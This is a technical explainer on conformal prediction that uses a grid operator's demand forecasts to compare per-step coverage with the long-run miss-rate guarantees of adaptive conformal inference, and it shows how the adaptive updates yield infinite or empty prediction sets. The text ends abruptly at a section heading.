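# What long-run coverage guarantees give up compared with per-step validity

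## Coverage at each step and coverage on average

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that add a margin of error to the output of a predictive model. Instead of a single answer, the user gets a prediction set, which contains every outcome classified as plausible before the true one is known. For a numerical outcome, such as tomorrow's electricity demand, the set is usually an interval, and for a category, such as a diagnosis, it is a list of labels. A miss is a step at which the true outcome falls outside the set. The user chooses a target miss rate α, for example 0.1, and a theorem relates the misses to that target.

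Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, trace the earliest form of conformal prediction to Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik in 1998. Much of its present popularity comes from how little it requires of the model, which can be a neural network, a linear regression or somebody's guess. But the data have to meet a condition that fails when the process behind them changes. For that situation, statisticians now offer a different guarantee, about the share of misses over a long run. People describe both guarantees as "90% coverage", but they differ greatly in what the user may conclude about any particular prediction.

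### Split conformal prediction with 99 past errors

Suppose a grid operator has a model that forecasts daily demand and tests it on 99 past days not used in training. For each day, the operator computes a score that grows with the mismatch between forecast and outcome. The simplest score is the absolute forecast error. The operator then takes the 90th smallest of the 99 errors, say 4.5 gigawatts. If the model forecasts 50 gigawatts for tomorrow, the prediction interval runs from 45.5 to 54.5 gigawatts.

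This method is called split conformal prediction because it uses separate data to train the model and to set the margin. With n past scores, the cutoff q is the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. The prediction set contains every outcome whose score is at most q.

The guarantee rests on exchangeability, the assumption that the order of the data carries no information, so the joint distribution stays the same under every reordering of the data points. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this, and so do draws without replacement from a finite pool. Under exchangeability, tomorrow's error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors made up of itself and the 99 old ones. The interval contains the true demand exactly when that rank is 90 or lower, which has probability 90/100. Ties between errors can only raise this probability. Angelopoulos,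 Barber and Bates show that without ties the coverage probability is exactly ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉/(n + 1), which exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1).

The coverage guarantee does not depend on the quality of the model. A bad model has large errors, so the 90th smallest is large and the interval is wide, but it still covers 90% of the time. Coverage alone therefore does not measure usefulness, and the choice of score matters a good deal in practice. For instance, dividing each error by an estimate of that day's noise gives narrow intervals on calm days and wide ones on volatile days. With fewer than nine past errors and α = 0.1, the required rank exceeds the number of errors, so the method returns the whole-space set. This set contains all possible outcomes, so it always covers but gives the operator no information.

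### Four things "90% coverage" can mean

At step t, X_t is the input (the weather forecast, say), Y_t is the outcome, and C_t(X_t) is the prediction set. The indicator err_t is 1 if the set does not contain the outcome and 0 if it does. The literature contains at least four guarantees, listed here roughly from most to least demanding.

- Coverage for every input: P(Y_t ∈ C_t(X_t) | X_t = x) ≥ 1 − α for every value x. The probability averages over possible histories and over the outcomes that can follow x, but not over inputs.
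- Coverage given the past: P(Y_t ∈ C_t(X_t) | all data before t) should equal, or come close to, 1 − α. The history is now a given, and the probability averages over the next input and its outcome. Much of the literature uses the name training-conditional coverage.
- Per-step validity: P(Y_t ∈ C_t(X_t)) ≥ 1 − α at each step t. This averages over histories, inputs and outcomes together. Textbooks call it marginal coverage, and it is what the rank argument delivers.
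- Long-run coverage: (err_1 + … + err_T)/T approaches α as T grows, on every data sequence. The average runs over steps in time, and no probability appears.

The order is only rough. Exact coverage for every input and exact coverage given the past each imply per-step validity, because one can average over the input or the past, but neither implies the other. Long-run coverage is a different kind of statement, since it concerns a realised count and holds without any assumption about where the data come from.

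### Per-step validity is an average over histories

The grid operator has one set of 99 errors, but the 90% in the rank argument is a probability over both tomorrow's demand and all the sets of 99 errors the operator might have had. Sarkar and Kuchibhotla (2023), in *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction*, make this explicit by treating the coverage of a finished prediction set as a random quantity. Per-step validity concerns the expected value of that coverage.

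For independent data without ties, the full distribution of coverage given the past is known. With 99 scores and α = 0.1, it is Beta(90, 10), with mean 0.9 and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. True coverage is therefore below 90% in about 46% of possible histories and below 85% in about 6%. The operator cannot tell from the guarantee whether their own history is one of these.

More data help. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, give a bound for independent observations whose scores have a continuous distribution. At step t, when t − 1 past scores are available, the expected distance between split conformal's coverage given the past and 1 − α is at most

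1/(2√(t + 1)) + 1/t.

The square-root term bounds the sampling noise in the cutoff, and the 1/t term allows for rounding to a whole rank. The bound is about 6 percentage points at step 100 and about half a point at step 10,000. It is conservative at step 100, where the actual figure from the Beta distribution is closer to 2.4 points.

To guard against histories with low coverage, a user can adopt a stronger requirement described by Sarkar and Kuchibhotla, that coverage given the past be at least 1 − α with probability at least 1 − δ over histories. In the running example, taking the 94th smallest error instead of the 90th gives at least 90% coverage for about 94% of histories, but it widens the interval. This protection requires independent draws and can fail under exchangeability alone, because the calibration scores may not settle around the true distribution.

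Per-step validity alone does not prevent very bad coverage given the past, although split conformal prediction on independent data avoids it. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the problem can occur in full conformal prediction, which avoids splitting the data by refitting the model with each candidate outcome included. If the inputs have a continuous distribution, there is always some score for which, with probability close to α, the history leaves the next set with zero coverage. The method then meets its 90% guarantee by being nearly always right after most histories and certainly wrong after the rest. The score in the proof is artificial, and nobody would choose it in practice.

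Per-step validity also does not guarantee the right share of misses over time. Suppose the operator keeps the original 99 errors forever and demand stays stable. Before the calibration data are drawn, each future day has a 90% chance of coverage. But once those errors are fixed, the long-run share of misses depends on them, and could be 14% instead of 10%. Adding each new error to the pool fixes this. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, on exchangeable data without ties, misses at different steps are then independent and the share of covered steps converges to 1 − α. So on stable data, the same procedure can provide both per-step validity and the right long-run average.

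### Why coverage for every input is out of reach

Coverage can vary widely between cases even when it is 90% overall. If weekdays make up 80% of the relevant days, and the operator's intervals cover 95% of weekdays and 70% of the remaining days, overall coverage is still 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023) give an example with more serious consequences in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*. Prediction sets for how strongly drug candidates bind to a target can reach their overall coverage while understating the uncertainty for the most promising compounds, which are the ones a laboratory will act on.

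The obvious remedy, requiring 90% coverage at every input value, works when inputs fall into a small number of categories. The operator computes a separate cutoff for each category from that category's past errors, and coverage then holds within each category if the data are exchangeable. A category with fewer than nine past errors gets the whole-space set. When inputs vary continuously, so that no exact value has positive probability, no method can usefully meet the requirement without assumptions about the distribution.

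Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof. Suppose a method achieves coverage for every input under every distribution of independent data. Let x be any input, such as one exact temperature, and let y be any outcome, however absurd, such as a demand of 500 gigawatts. Suppose also that a second world matches the real one except that, with a tiny probability ε on each day, the temperature is exactly x and the demand exactly y. In this second world x always comes with y, so the method's set at x must contain y with probability at least 1 − α. But a history of n days contains such a day with probability at most nε, so histories from the two worlds become indistinguishable as ε shrinks. The method's set at x must therefore contain y with probability at least 1 − α in the real world too. Since y was arbitrary, this holds for every outcome. When outcomes are numerical, the set therefore has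 infinite length with probability at least 1 − α.

A rule that ignores the data does just as well. It returns the whole space with probability 0.9 and the empty set with probability 0.1, which gives 90% coverage at every input. The theorem also rules out a method that gives short intervals for smooth, well-behaved distributions and infinite ones only for strange cases. Such a method would have to maintain coverage in the strange cases too, and no finite sample can verify that the distribution is smooth.

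Intermediate guarantees are possible. Gibbs and colleagues achieve exact coverage over any finite collection of groups chosen in advance, including overlapping ones. They also restate coverage for every input as correct coverage under every reweighting of the inputs, which is relevant when the data change. In the weekday example, if the two kinds of day became equally common and nothing else changed, overall coverage would drop from 90% to 82.5%. A method with coverage for every input would avoid this drop, but no such method can be informative without assumptions.

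### What a distribution shift does to the guarantee

A change in the mix of inputs is a mild form of distribution shift, which is any change over time in the process that generates the data. The relation between input and outcome can also change, and this damages coverage more. Suppose the grid operator's errors spread evenly between 0 and 5 gigawatts, so that the 90th smallest of 99 is 4.5 on average. A new tariff alters how households use power, and errors now spread evenly between 0 and 10. The interval still extends 4.5 gigawatts either side of the forecast, so it covers the outcome only 45% of the time. The original 90% was calculated correctly, but tomorrow's error is no longer equally likely to take each rank among the hundred, because large ranks have become far more common.

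Recalibrating on all past errors restores coverage slowly. After another 99 days, half the errors in the pool come from the new tariff period, the cutoff has risen to about 8 gigawatts, and coverage is near 80%. Coverage takes roughly 900 days under the new tariff to return to 89%, and a second change would make it fall again.

Reweighting the past scores restores validity when the mix of inputs changes in a way that is known or can be estimated from inputs without outcomes. The operator can also run a sequential test of exchangeability, which Angelopoulos and colleagues build from the ranks of successive scores. The test keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level. An alarm signals that the old guarantee has lapsed, but it does not supply a valid interval for the next day. Gui and colleagues stress that guarantees at each step always need some assumption about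 the data stream, while drift and sudden changepoints are common in practice.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, responded by changing the goal to long-run coverage. Their method, adaptive conformal inference (ACI), enlarges the next set after a miss and shrinks it after a covered step, and its share of misses approaches α whatever process generates the data. The data may drift, jump, be chosen by an opponent who wants the method to fail, or not be random at all. Average coverage is appealing largely because it still makes sense for data that aren't random. On a fixed sequence of numbers, a set computed from the past either contains the next number or does not, so a 90% probability for that step is meaningless, but misses can still be counted. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe long-run coverage as the best one can generally hope for when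 the sequence is arbitrary.

The same change of goal appears in engineering. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) first states the split conformal guarantee, whose probability is taken jointly over the calibration set and a new data point, and then turns to ACI for repeated predictions over time. Switching to ACI would give the grid operator roughly 100 misses in 1,000 days, if that run is long enough, whether or not the tariff changed. The count would be the same whether the misses were scattered over the three years or fell on consecutive days.

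## How adaptive updates force the average miss rate to its target

ACI controls the number of misses by feedback. The target miss rate α stays fixed, and the method moves a second number, the working level α_t, which is the miss rate it currently aims at. Each day the grid operator builds an ordinary conformal interval as if α_t were the target, waits for the outcome, and then applies the update that Gibbs and Candès introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*:

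α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

The step size γ is a small positive number. Gibbs and Candès use 0.005 in their experiments and start from α_1 = α. With α = 0.1, a covered step raises the working level by 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.0005, and a miss lowers it by 0.005 × 0.9 = 0.0045, which makes the next set larger. One miss therefore cancels nine covered steps, so the working level returns to its starting point only when exactly one step in ten has been a miss.

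The table covers five days. To simplify the arithmetic, the operator keeps the original 99 forecast errors, and the cutoff is the error whose rank is 100(1 − α_t), rounded up.

| Day | Working level α_t | Rank of the cutoff | Outcome | Change in α_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 | 90th | covered | +0.0005 |
| 2 | 0.1005 | 90th | covered | +0.0005 |
| 3 | 0.1010 | 90th | miss | −0.0045 |
| 4 | 0.0965 | 91st | miss | −0.0045 |
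| 5 | 0.0920 | 91st | covered | +0.0005 |

Day 6 starts at 0.0925. Two misses in a row have moved the cutoff by only one rank, or about 0.05 gigawatts if the errors are spread evenly between 0 and 5. The method reacts slowly with this step size, so any control over the average has to come from many small corrections.

### Summing the updates

Adding up the first T updates gives the total change in the working level, because all the intermediate values cancel:

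α_{T+1} − α_1 = γ[(α − err_1) + … + (α − err_T)].

Dividing by γ and switching signs gives

Σ(err_t − α) = (α_1 − α_{T+1})/γ.

The left side is the excess of misses, meaning the number of misses so far minus the number the target allows. Over the five days in the table it is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the right side is (0.1 − 0.0925)/0.005, which is also 1.5. So the working level is only a record of the excess, in units of γ, and contains no information about when the misses happened.

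This identity alone does not guarantee the target miss rate, because it would still hold if every step were a miss and the working level α_t fell without limit. The method prevents this by returning the whole space when α_t is below 0 and the empty set when α_t is above 1.

With that convention, the working level stays between −γ and 1 + γ. The level falls only after a miss, and a miss cannot happen when the level is below 0, because the set then contains every outcome. Any fall therefore starts from at least 0, and since one update moves the level by less than γ, it ends above −γ. Similarly, the level rises only after a covered step, which cannot happen when the level is above 1, because the set is then empty. Any rise therefore starts from at most 1 and ends below 1 + γ.

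The excess of misses is therefore at most the distance from α_1 to the far end of this range, divided by γ. Dividing again by T gives the finite-time bound that Gibbs and Candès prove:

|(err_1 + … + err_T)/T − α| ≤ (max{α_1, 1 − α_1} + γ)/(γT).

Only T changes as the run gets longer, so the right side shrinks to zero and the share of misses converges to α. This result does not depend on how the outcomes arose.

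### The bound after 1,000 and 10,000 steps

For α = 0.1, γ = 0.005 and α_1 = 0.1, the bound is 0.905/(0.005T) = 181/T. After 1,000 steps, the share of misses may therefore differ from 10% by up to 18.1 percentage points. This seems almost useless, since at face value it allows any miss rate from 0% to 28.1%.

The upper end of that range is far higher than necessary. Gibbs and Candès state only the two-sided bound, but their floor of −γ for the working level gives a sharper limit on misses. The level can fall by at most 0.1 + 0.005 = 0.105 from its start, so the number of misses can exceed 10% of the steps by at most 0.105/0.005 = 21, however long the run lasts. After 1,000 steps there can be at most 121 misses, or 12.1%. After 10,000 steps the limit is 1,021 misses, or 10.21%, while the two-sided bound allows a deviation of 1.81 percentage points.

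The asymmetry arises because the working level starts at 0.1, which is close to 0, where the method stops missing, and far from 1, where it stops covering. Suppose the forecasts improve so much that every new error is smaller than all 99 old ones. Each day is then a covered step, so the working level rises by 0.0005 a day and takes about 1,800 days to get from 0.1 to 1. A run of 1,000 steps without a miss is therefore possible. By step 10,000, the empty sets have raised the number of misses to at least 819, so the share of misses lies between 8.19% and 10.21%.

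An operator who mainly wants to avoid too many misses can tighten the cap by starting the working level lower. With α_1 = 0.02, the excess is at most 5, but the intervals are wider in the early weeks. The cap depends on knowing where the working level starts, and it is looser for a stretch of days that begins mid-run.

Gibbs and Candès argue that the two-sided bound can hardly be improved without assuming something about how good the starting value is. They consider an idealised case with one correct working level α*, at which the sets miss at exactly the target rate, and they replace each miss indicator with its expected value. The average deviation then approaches |α_1 − α*|/(γT) as the run gets longer. This has the same form as the general bound, with the distance to the correct level in place of the largest possible distance. For example, if demand becomes harder to forecast and the operator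 needs a working level of 0.02 to miss 10% of the time, the method accumulates about (0.1 − 0.02)/0.005 = 16 excess misses as the working level falls from 0.1 to 0.02. These misses are offset only if the working level later rises again.

A larger step size makes the bound tighter. With γ = 0.05, the two-sided bound keeps the average miss rate over 1,000 steps within 1.9 percentage points of its target, and the one-sided bound caps it at 10.3%. But a single miss then lowers the working level from 0.1 to 0.055, and three in a row take it below 0. Gibbs and Candès chose 0.005 because the working level stayed fairly stable while still responding to the shifts in their data. Choosing γ by the bound alone would be a mistake, because increasing γ also makes the sets more erratic.

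### Moving the cutoff directly

Many later papers skip the working level and adjust the cutoff on the score itself. In this threshold form, the cutoff q_t follows the update

q_{t+1} = q_t + η(err_t − α).

The sign is reversed because a higher cutoff means a larger set. With η = 0.1 gigawatts, the operator widens the interval by 0.09 gigawatts on each side after a miss and narrows it by 0.01 after a covered day. Summing the updates now gives Σ(err_t − α) = (q_{T+1} − q_1)/η.

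If all scores lie between 0 and B, the cutoff also has natural limits. At B or above, the set covers every outcome that can occur, and below 0 it is empty. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, show that a cutoff that starts between 0 and B stays between −αη and B + (1 − α)η. The two limits are B + η apart, so for a constant step size

|(err_1 + … + err_T)/T − α| ≤ (B + η)/(ηT).

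The score function may change at every step, so the operator can retrain the model daily without affecting the bound. The same paper gives a weaker bound for step sizes that shrink over time.

The 12.1% cap does not apply to this version. If forecast errors can never exceed 20 gigawatts and the cutoff starts at 4.5, the two-sided bound is (20.1/0.1)/T = 201/T, which is similar to the earlier one. But the cutoff now starts near the low end of its range, where sets are empty, and can rise a long way before misses become impossible. Misses can exceed the target by about 156, so the cap after 1,000 days is 25.6%, while they can fall short of it by only about 45. Two methods with the same stated guarantee can therefore permit very different numbers of misses in the first few years.

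*Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani, 2023) shows that ACI is a case of the threshold form, with β_t as the score and 1 − α_t as the cutoff. Here β_t is the lowest quantile level of the past scores that would have covered the outcome at step t. Since β_t always lies between 0 and 1, ACI has a bound on its miss rate even when the original scores can be arbitrarily large. The threshold form applied directly to the original scores needs them to have a finite limit. Users can run it without knowing this limit, but they then cannot calculate how many excess misses to expect by a given date.

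The update is also a gradient step on the quantile loss, which is 1 − α times the gap when the cutoff is below the score and α times the gap when it is above. On stable data, the cutoff with the lowest expected loss is the (1 − α) quantile of the scores, which is the cutoff the operator would choose if they knew the distribution. This explains why the updates tend to move the cutoff in a sensible direction, but the coverage proof doesn't use it.

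### What the proof needs

The argument only adds up the updates and uses no probability. *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (2026) repeats the proof for a sequence of logged actions and states that it does not require exchangeability, stationarity, any assumption about the distribution, or even exogeneity (the condition that the data do not respond to the system's own choices). So the bound would still hold if households read the operator's published interval and changed their consumption in response.

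The operator must learn each outcome to compute err_t and make the update. If outcomes arrive on only some days and the operator updates only on those days, the guarantee is limited to them.

The sets must also be able to reach the extremes, a condition that is easy to break by accident. *SPLICE* (2026), which applies ACI to filling gaps in time series, clamps the working level between 0.001 and 0.999 and then derives a bound of 99.8/T by summing the updates as above. But whenever the clamp cuts an update short, the sum no longer matches the change in the working level. Suppose the set at level 0.001 is finite and every outcome falls outside it. The level drops to 0.001 and stays there, and the miss rate is 100%, although the stated bound would put it below 20% after 1,000 steps. The clamped version therefore has no coverage guarantee for arbitrary sequences. *SPLICE* reports measured coverage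 much closer to the target than its worst-case bound, so the clamp may have done little harm on its data.

The proof requires little else of the sets. Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning*, note that the result holds for any nested family of sets, where a larger value of the adjustable parameter always gives a set that contains the smaller ones. Intervals of adjustable width around a guess are an example. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani also let the user propose each cutoff by any rule based on past data, provided it stays within the range of the scores. They add a correction that depends on the running excess of misses over the target. Once the excess passes an allowance, which may grow but more slowly than T, the correction is large enough to force a covered step. If misses fall short of the target by more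 than the allowance, it forces a miss. The share of misses therefore converges to α however bad the proposed cutoffs are.

Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström (2024), in *Beyond Conformal Predictors*, conclude that ACI does not need conformal prediction and that its proof does not even require nested sets. Random sets would satisfy the bound, as long as the method returns the whole space at working levels of 0 or less and the empty set at levels of 1 or more. They still recommend nested sets, because the stated confidence levels make no sense without them. In their medical example, a model without nesting includes chronic lung disease among the plausible diagnoses at 70% confidence but rules it out at 99%.

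If the guarantee holds whatever the predictor, conformal sets must be justified by their size or some other practical advantage. Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström tested this on two datasets known to violate exchangeability. For images of handwritten digits, they compared a conformal method based on nearest neighbours with a simpler rule that includes a digit if enough of the nearest neighbours carry that label. With a 10% target, the conformal method missed 10.0% of the time and included 0.039 wrong digits per set on average. The simpler rule missed 9.2% of the time and included 0.051, so the conformal sets were slightly more efficient. But the computation needed for each conformal set grew with the square of the number of past examples, while for the simpler rule it grew linearly.

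On wine-quality scores, conformal intervals and the textbook intervals from least-squares regression both missed 9.9% of the time, and the finite intervals from each method averaged 2.40 points wide. The main difference was that 0.08% of the conformal intervals were infinite, compared with 0.22% of the least-squares intervals.

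## Why adaptive updates produce infinite and empty sets

ACI outputs the whole space as its prediction set when its working level falls below 0, and the empty set when the level rises above 1. These sets keep the level bounded, but the user receives them as actual predictions. How many appear depends on the step size and the data.

Suppose the grid operator uses a step size of γ = 0.05, so that a miss lowers the level by 0.045 and a covered step raises it by 0.005. Three misses in a row take the level from 0.1 to 0.055, then 0.01, then −0.035. The next seven intervals are infinite, regardless of how hard those days are to forecast, and the level is then exactly 0.

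Implementations differ in the set they return when the level is exactly 0. Under the quantile formula in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, the cutoff at 0 is the largest past score, so the eighth interval is finite. *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series* (Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues, 2022) and *Bellman Conformal Inference* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) define the set as the whole space at 0 as well as below it. The operator's rule takes the error with rank 100(1 − α_t), rounded up. With 99 errors, that rank does not exist when the level is below 0.01, so the rule also gives infinite intervals at 0 and 0.005, for a total of nine infinite intervals. The examples below use the first convention, which gives the whole space only when the level is below 0.

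Angelopoulos and colleagues note in their paper on conformal PID control that, without assumptions about the data, only trivial methods with infinite intervals can guarantee coverage at a given step. ACI needs to guarantee coverage only at steps where enough misses have built up, so it can issue finite intervals at other steps.

### Two extreme streams

Suppose the operator's forecasts keep getting worse, so that each day's error is larger than every earlier one. ACI's widest finite interval extends only to the largest past error, so every finite interval misses. With γ = 0.05, the first three intervals miss and seven infinite ones follow. The next interval is finite and misses, which lowers the level from 0 to −0.045, and nine infinite intervals then bring it back to 0. This cycle repeats indefinitely.

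The share of misses converges to 10%, as guaranteed, but every informative interval was wrong. A rule that alternated such sets without looking at the data would have the same miss rate.

The step size γ affects only how many misses occur before the first infinite interval, which is 23 when γ = 0.005. It doesn't affect the cycle that follows, because a miss always lowers the working miscoverage level by as much as nine covered steps raise it.

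If the forecasts then become exactly right, any non-empty interval around them covers, so the level rises by 0.005 a day and reaches 1 after 180 days. The next set is empty and misses, the level drops to 0.955, and nine covered days bring it back to 1. From then on, the operator gets a useless, empty set every tenth day despite the perfect forecasts, because the updates maintain a 10% miss rate and only empty sets miss.

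The proof that the miss rate converges to α relies on both infinite and empty sets, but an operator who only wants to avoid too many misses can do without the empty ones. This is because the cap of 21 excess misses derived earlier for γ = 0.005 depends only on the floor of the working level. Zaffran and colleagues return the point forecast alone, instead of the empty set, when the working level is 1 or more. If the forecasts were exact, this version would never miss, so its miss rate would stay at 0% instead of approaching 10%, which few users would mind.

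However, letting the level rise without limit is dangerous. After 10,000 days without a miss, with γ = 0.005, the level would be 5.1. If the forecasts then failed, the method would issue about 900 single-point sets in a row before the level fell below 1. Clipping the level at 1 prevents this and preserves the cap, because the level then never exceeds the value implied by the count of misses. Clipping at the bottom has the opposite effect, as shown below.

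### How often infinite intervals occur

Zaffran and colleagues made an early count of infinite intervals, using simulated series with correlated noise and a random forest as the forecasting model. In the setting with the weakest correlation, ACI with γ = 0.05 produced 562 infinite intervals, about 1.1% of the 50,000 predictions. The number was orders of magnitude smaller with γ = 0.01.

Zaffran and colleagues also checked whether the infinite intervals came at difficult moments, defined as steps where the version with γ = 0.01 gave a finite interval and missed. Only 53 of the 562 infinite intervals (9.4%) came at such steps. Since that version aimed to miss 10% of all steps, this is about what chance would produce. They suggest that the larger step size narrows the intervals quickly when errors are small, so the intervals miss some easy outcomes and the method then compensates with infinite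 ones.

A larger step size γ makes the working level vary more around the target α, so it is more likely to fall below zero. For stable data and small γ, the analysis by Zaffran and colleagues implies a variance of about γα(1 − α)/2. With α = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 0.047 for γ = 0.05 and 0.021 for γ = 0.01. Zero is therefore about two standard deviations below the target in the first case and nearly five in the second.

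Yang and colleagues later compared two step sizes on real data, with the same 10% target. They forecast daily returns and volatility for three stocks, and the popularity of "deep learning" as a Google search term.

| Data | Smaller step size | Infinite intervals | Larger step size | Infinite intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated series (Zaffran and colleagues) | 0.01 | far fewer | 0.05 | 1.1% |
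| Returns of one stock (Yang and colleagues) | 0.008 | none | 0.1 | 2.89% |
| Volatility of one stock (Yang and colleagues) | 0.008 | none | 0.1 | 8.85% |
| Google searches (Yang and colleagues) | 0.008 | none | 0.1 | 2.81% |

At 8.85%, an analyst would get no usable volatility interval on about 22 of the 250 trading days in a year. But on the search data, the larger step size cut the standard deviation of the local miss rate, measured over a moving window, from 1.6 to 0.4 percentage points. So a user who wants the miss rate to stay near its target over shorter periods has to accept some infinite intervals.

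Infinite intervals also complicate comparisons between methods, since a single one makes the average length infinite. Yang and colleagues exclude them from the average, which makes any method that produces many of them look better than it is. Zaffran and colleagues report the median length, or replace each infinite bound with the largest error in the test period. The median stays finite as long as fewer than half of the intervals are infinite, so it can hide them. Any of these length figures should be reported with the share of infinite intervals.

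Counts of empty sets, which occur when the level is 1 or more, are harder to find. Zaffran and colleagues say the level rarely gets that high, because α is small and the level starts far from 1.

### Clipping and substitution

The simplest way to avoid infinite intervals is to stop the working level from falling too low. *Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Step Ahead Time-Series Forecasting Online* (2024) applies ACI separately to each step of a forecast and discusses a floor of 2/n for one of its algorithms, where n is the number of past examples. This floor keeps the intervals finite in all but unusual cases. The paper's finite-sample bounds may fail when the floor is used, but the paper describes it as prudent for some uses.

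A floor on the level discards part of the effect of past misses, and the clamp in *SPLICE* has the same weakness. With a floor of 0 and γ = 0.05, three misses at the start leave the level at 0 instead of −0.035. The method therefore leaves 0.7 of a miss (0.035/0.05) uncounted and is not forced to produce the seven covered steps that would have offset it.

The operator can also keep the update and replace each infinite interval with one that extends to the largest past error. On stable data, this adds very few misses. The next error exceeds the largest of 99 past errors with probability 1%, so if 1.1% of intervals need replacing, the operator gets roughly one extra miss in 9,000 predictions. But when errors keep growing, the replacement always misses. The method may still count 10% misses if it treats the hidden infinite intervals as covered, but the published intervals would miss every day.

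Zaffran and colleagues' method, AgACI, runs ACI with several step sizes and averages the resulting intervals. An average needs finite endpoints, so AgACI first replaces infinite bounds with fixed finite values. Its coverage was above 89.8% in their main simulations, but they left open whether the long-run guarantee still holds.

### Moving the cutoff on the score scale

Angelopoulos and colleagues claim that quantile tracking, their name for the threshold form of ACI, does not return infinite sets after a series of misses. This is literally true, since a finite number of finite updates cannot make the cutoff infinite. But their proof for this method requires bounded scores, and with bounded scores a finite interval can contain every possible outcome.

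Suppose the operator's forecast errors can never exceed B = 20 gigawatts and the cutoff has reached 20. With a forecast of 50 gigawatts, the interval runs from 30 to 70, which only restates the limit on the errors. An operator who does not know the limit could easily mistake the interval for an informative prediction.

The extreme stream also looks much the same. Suppose η = 0.1 gigawatts and an opponent causes a miss whenever the cutoff is below 20. The cutoff rises until it passes 20, and from then on one interval misses for every nine that cannot miss.

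Liu, Dobriban and Orabona (2026) point out in *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* that an algorithm may also output a negative radius. This doesn't change the coverage calculation, because the resulting empty set counts as a miss.

The threshold form does differ from ACI when scores have no limit. If errors grow by 1 gigawatt a day, a cutoff that rises by at most 0.09 gigawatts a day never catches up, and every day is a miss. ACI would still reach its 10% target by issuing infinite intervals. Liu and colleagues give a bound that shows where the threshold form stops working. If the score at step t is at most Dt^q and the cutoff starts at 0, the average miss rate after T steps is within

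DT^(q−1)/η + 1/T

of its target. This shrinks to zero when q is below 1, so errors may grow like the square root of time. For linear growth, q = 1 and the first term stays at D/η. The finite intervals therefore come at the cost of the guarantee on such data.

Conformal PID control corrects for excess misses, which extends the guarantee to unbounded scores. In one version, this correction jumps to plus or minus infinity once the excess passes a threshold. The method can therefore still produce infinite sets, but it does so less often. With the constant that Yang and colleagues chose for a series of 1,000 steps, the excess would have to reach about 124 misses at step 1,000 before the correction became infinite. They observed no infinite intervals from conformal PID in their experiments, which is unsurprising with such a high threshold.

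*Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) removes both extremes. The method combines many PID controllers, clips the correction so that it stays finite, and keeps the cutoff from going below 0. In one simulation with a 90% target, 343 such controllers had coverage between 90.1% and 90.9%, so the clipping did no visible harm there. But the theorem for the combined interval only limits the miss rate from above, and it requires a stability condition.

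With a very large step size, the threshold form relies even more on uninformative sets. *Error-Quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adds a term to the update that depends on the size of each error. One of its coverage proofs shows that several covered steps follow each miss if the step size exceeds 2NB, where N is 1/α rounded down. For the operator, the step size would have to exceed 400 gigawatts. If we ignore the extra term, a miss at a cutoff between 0 and 20 would raise the next cutoff above 360, and the next nine intervals could not miss. This controls coverage tightly over short periods, but only by making nearly all the intervals useless.

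### Planning ahead

Bellman conformal inference (Yang and colleagues) is designed to avoid extreme sets by planning several steps ahead. At each step, it uses recent data to estimate how often the forecasting model's intervals for the next few steps would miss. It then chooses a working level that keeps the intervals short without too many predicted misses. The weight on misses in this calculation, λ_t, rises after a miss and falls after a covered step.

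The method updates the weight λ_t instead of the working level, so a few misses make it more conservative without immediately forcing an infinite interval. But the forecasts used for planning may be wrong, so the coverage proof requires the same safeguard as before. The method returns the whole space when λ_t reaches a maximum and the empty set when λ_t falls to 0 or below. If every finite set misses, each ten steps again contain one miss and nine whole-space sets.

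On real data, the method produced no infinite intervals in the main experiments when it planned three steps ahead, whereas ACI with γ = 0.1 did. With horizons of seven to nine steps, 5–6% of intervals were infinite on the search data and one volatility series, and the intervals became only slightly shorter. Yang and colleagues recommend short horizons because forecasts for distant steps tend to be less accurate.

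### Acting on a whole-space or empty set

When an interval is infinite, the operator has to plan without a forecast range, for example by scheduling enough reserve for the highest demand the network can carry. If the outcome has known limits, the operator can cut the interval down to them without causing any misses, as with French electricity prices, which market rules cap. Given the simulation results above, an infinite interval is not a reliable sign that the day is unusually uncertain.

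An empty set rules out every outcome, so nobody can act on it as a prediction. The operator can publish the point forecast or the last non-empty interval instead, while still counting the step as a miss in the update. The published sets then miss no more often than the internal ones, so the cap on misses still holds. The cap may not hold if the operator replaces an infinite interval with a finite one, because the smaller published set can miss an outcome that the internal one covers.

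Users may prefer to act only on informative intervals. *Online selective conformal inference* (2025) studies a rule under which the user reports an interval only if it is shorter than a chosen length. Its theory for this rule requires assumptions about the data, including that the noise level varies continuously between two positive limits.

This selection changes the miss rate even when the overall rate is correct. If a share w of all sets are whole-space and the overall miss rate is α, the miss rate among the remaining sets is α/(1 − w). With 8.85% infinite intervals and a 10% overall rate, this is only about 11%. When errors grow every day, w is 90%, and the intervals the operator acts on miss every time.

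## Useless strategies that meet the long-run target

On the most hostile data streams, ACI ends up repeating a cycle of nine sets that cannot miss and one that does. A method can also follow this cycle from the start, without looking at any data. Bhatnagar and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both describe such strategies, which meet the long-run target on every sequence but give the user no information. Long-run coverage therefore needs a second criterion, and a convenient way to test a candidate is to check whether it rules out these strategies.

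### A schedule of whole-space and empty sets

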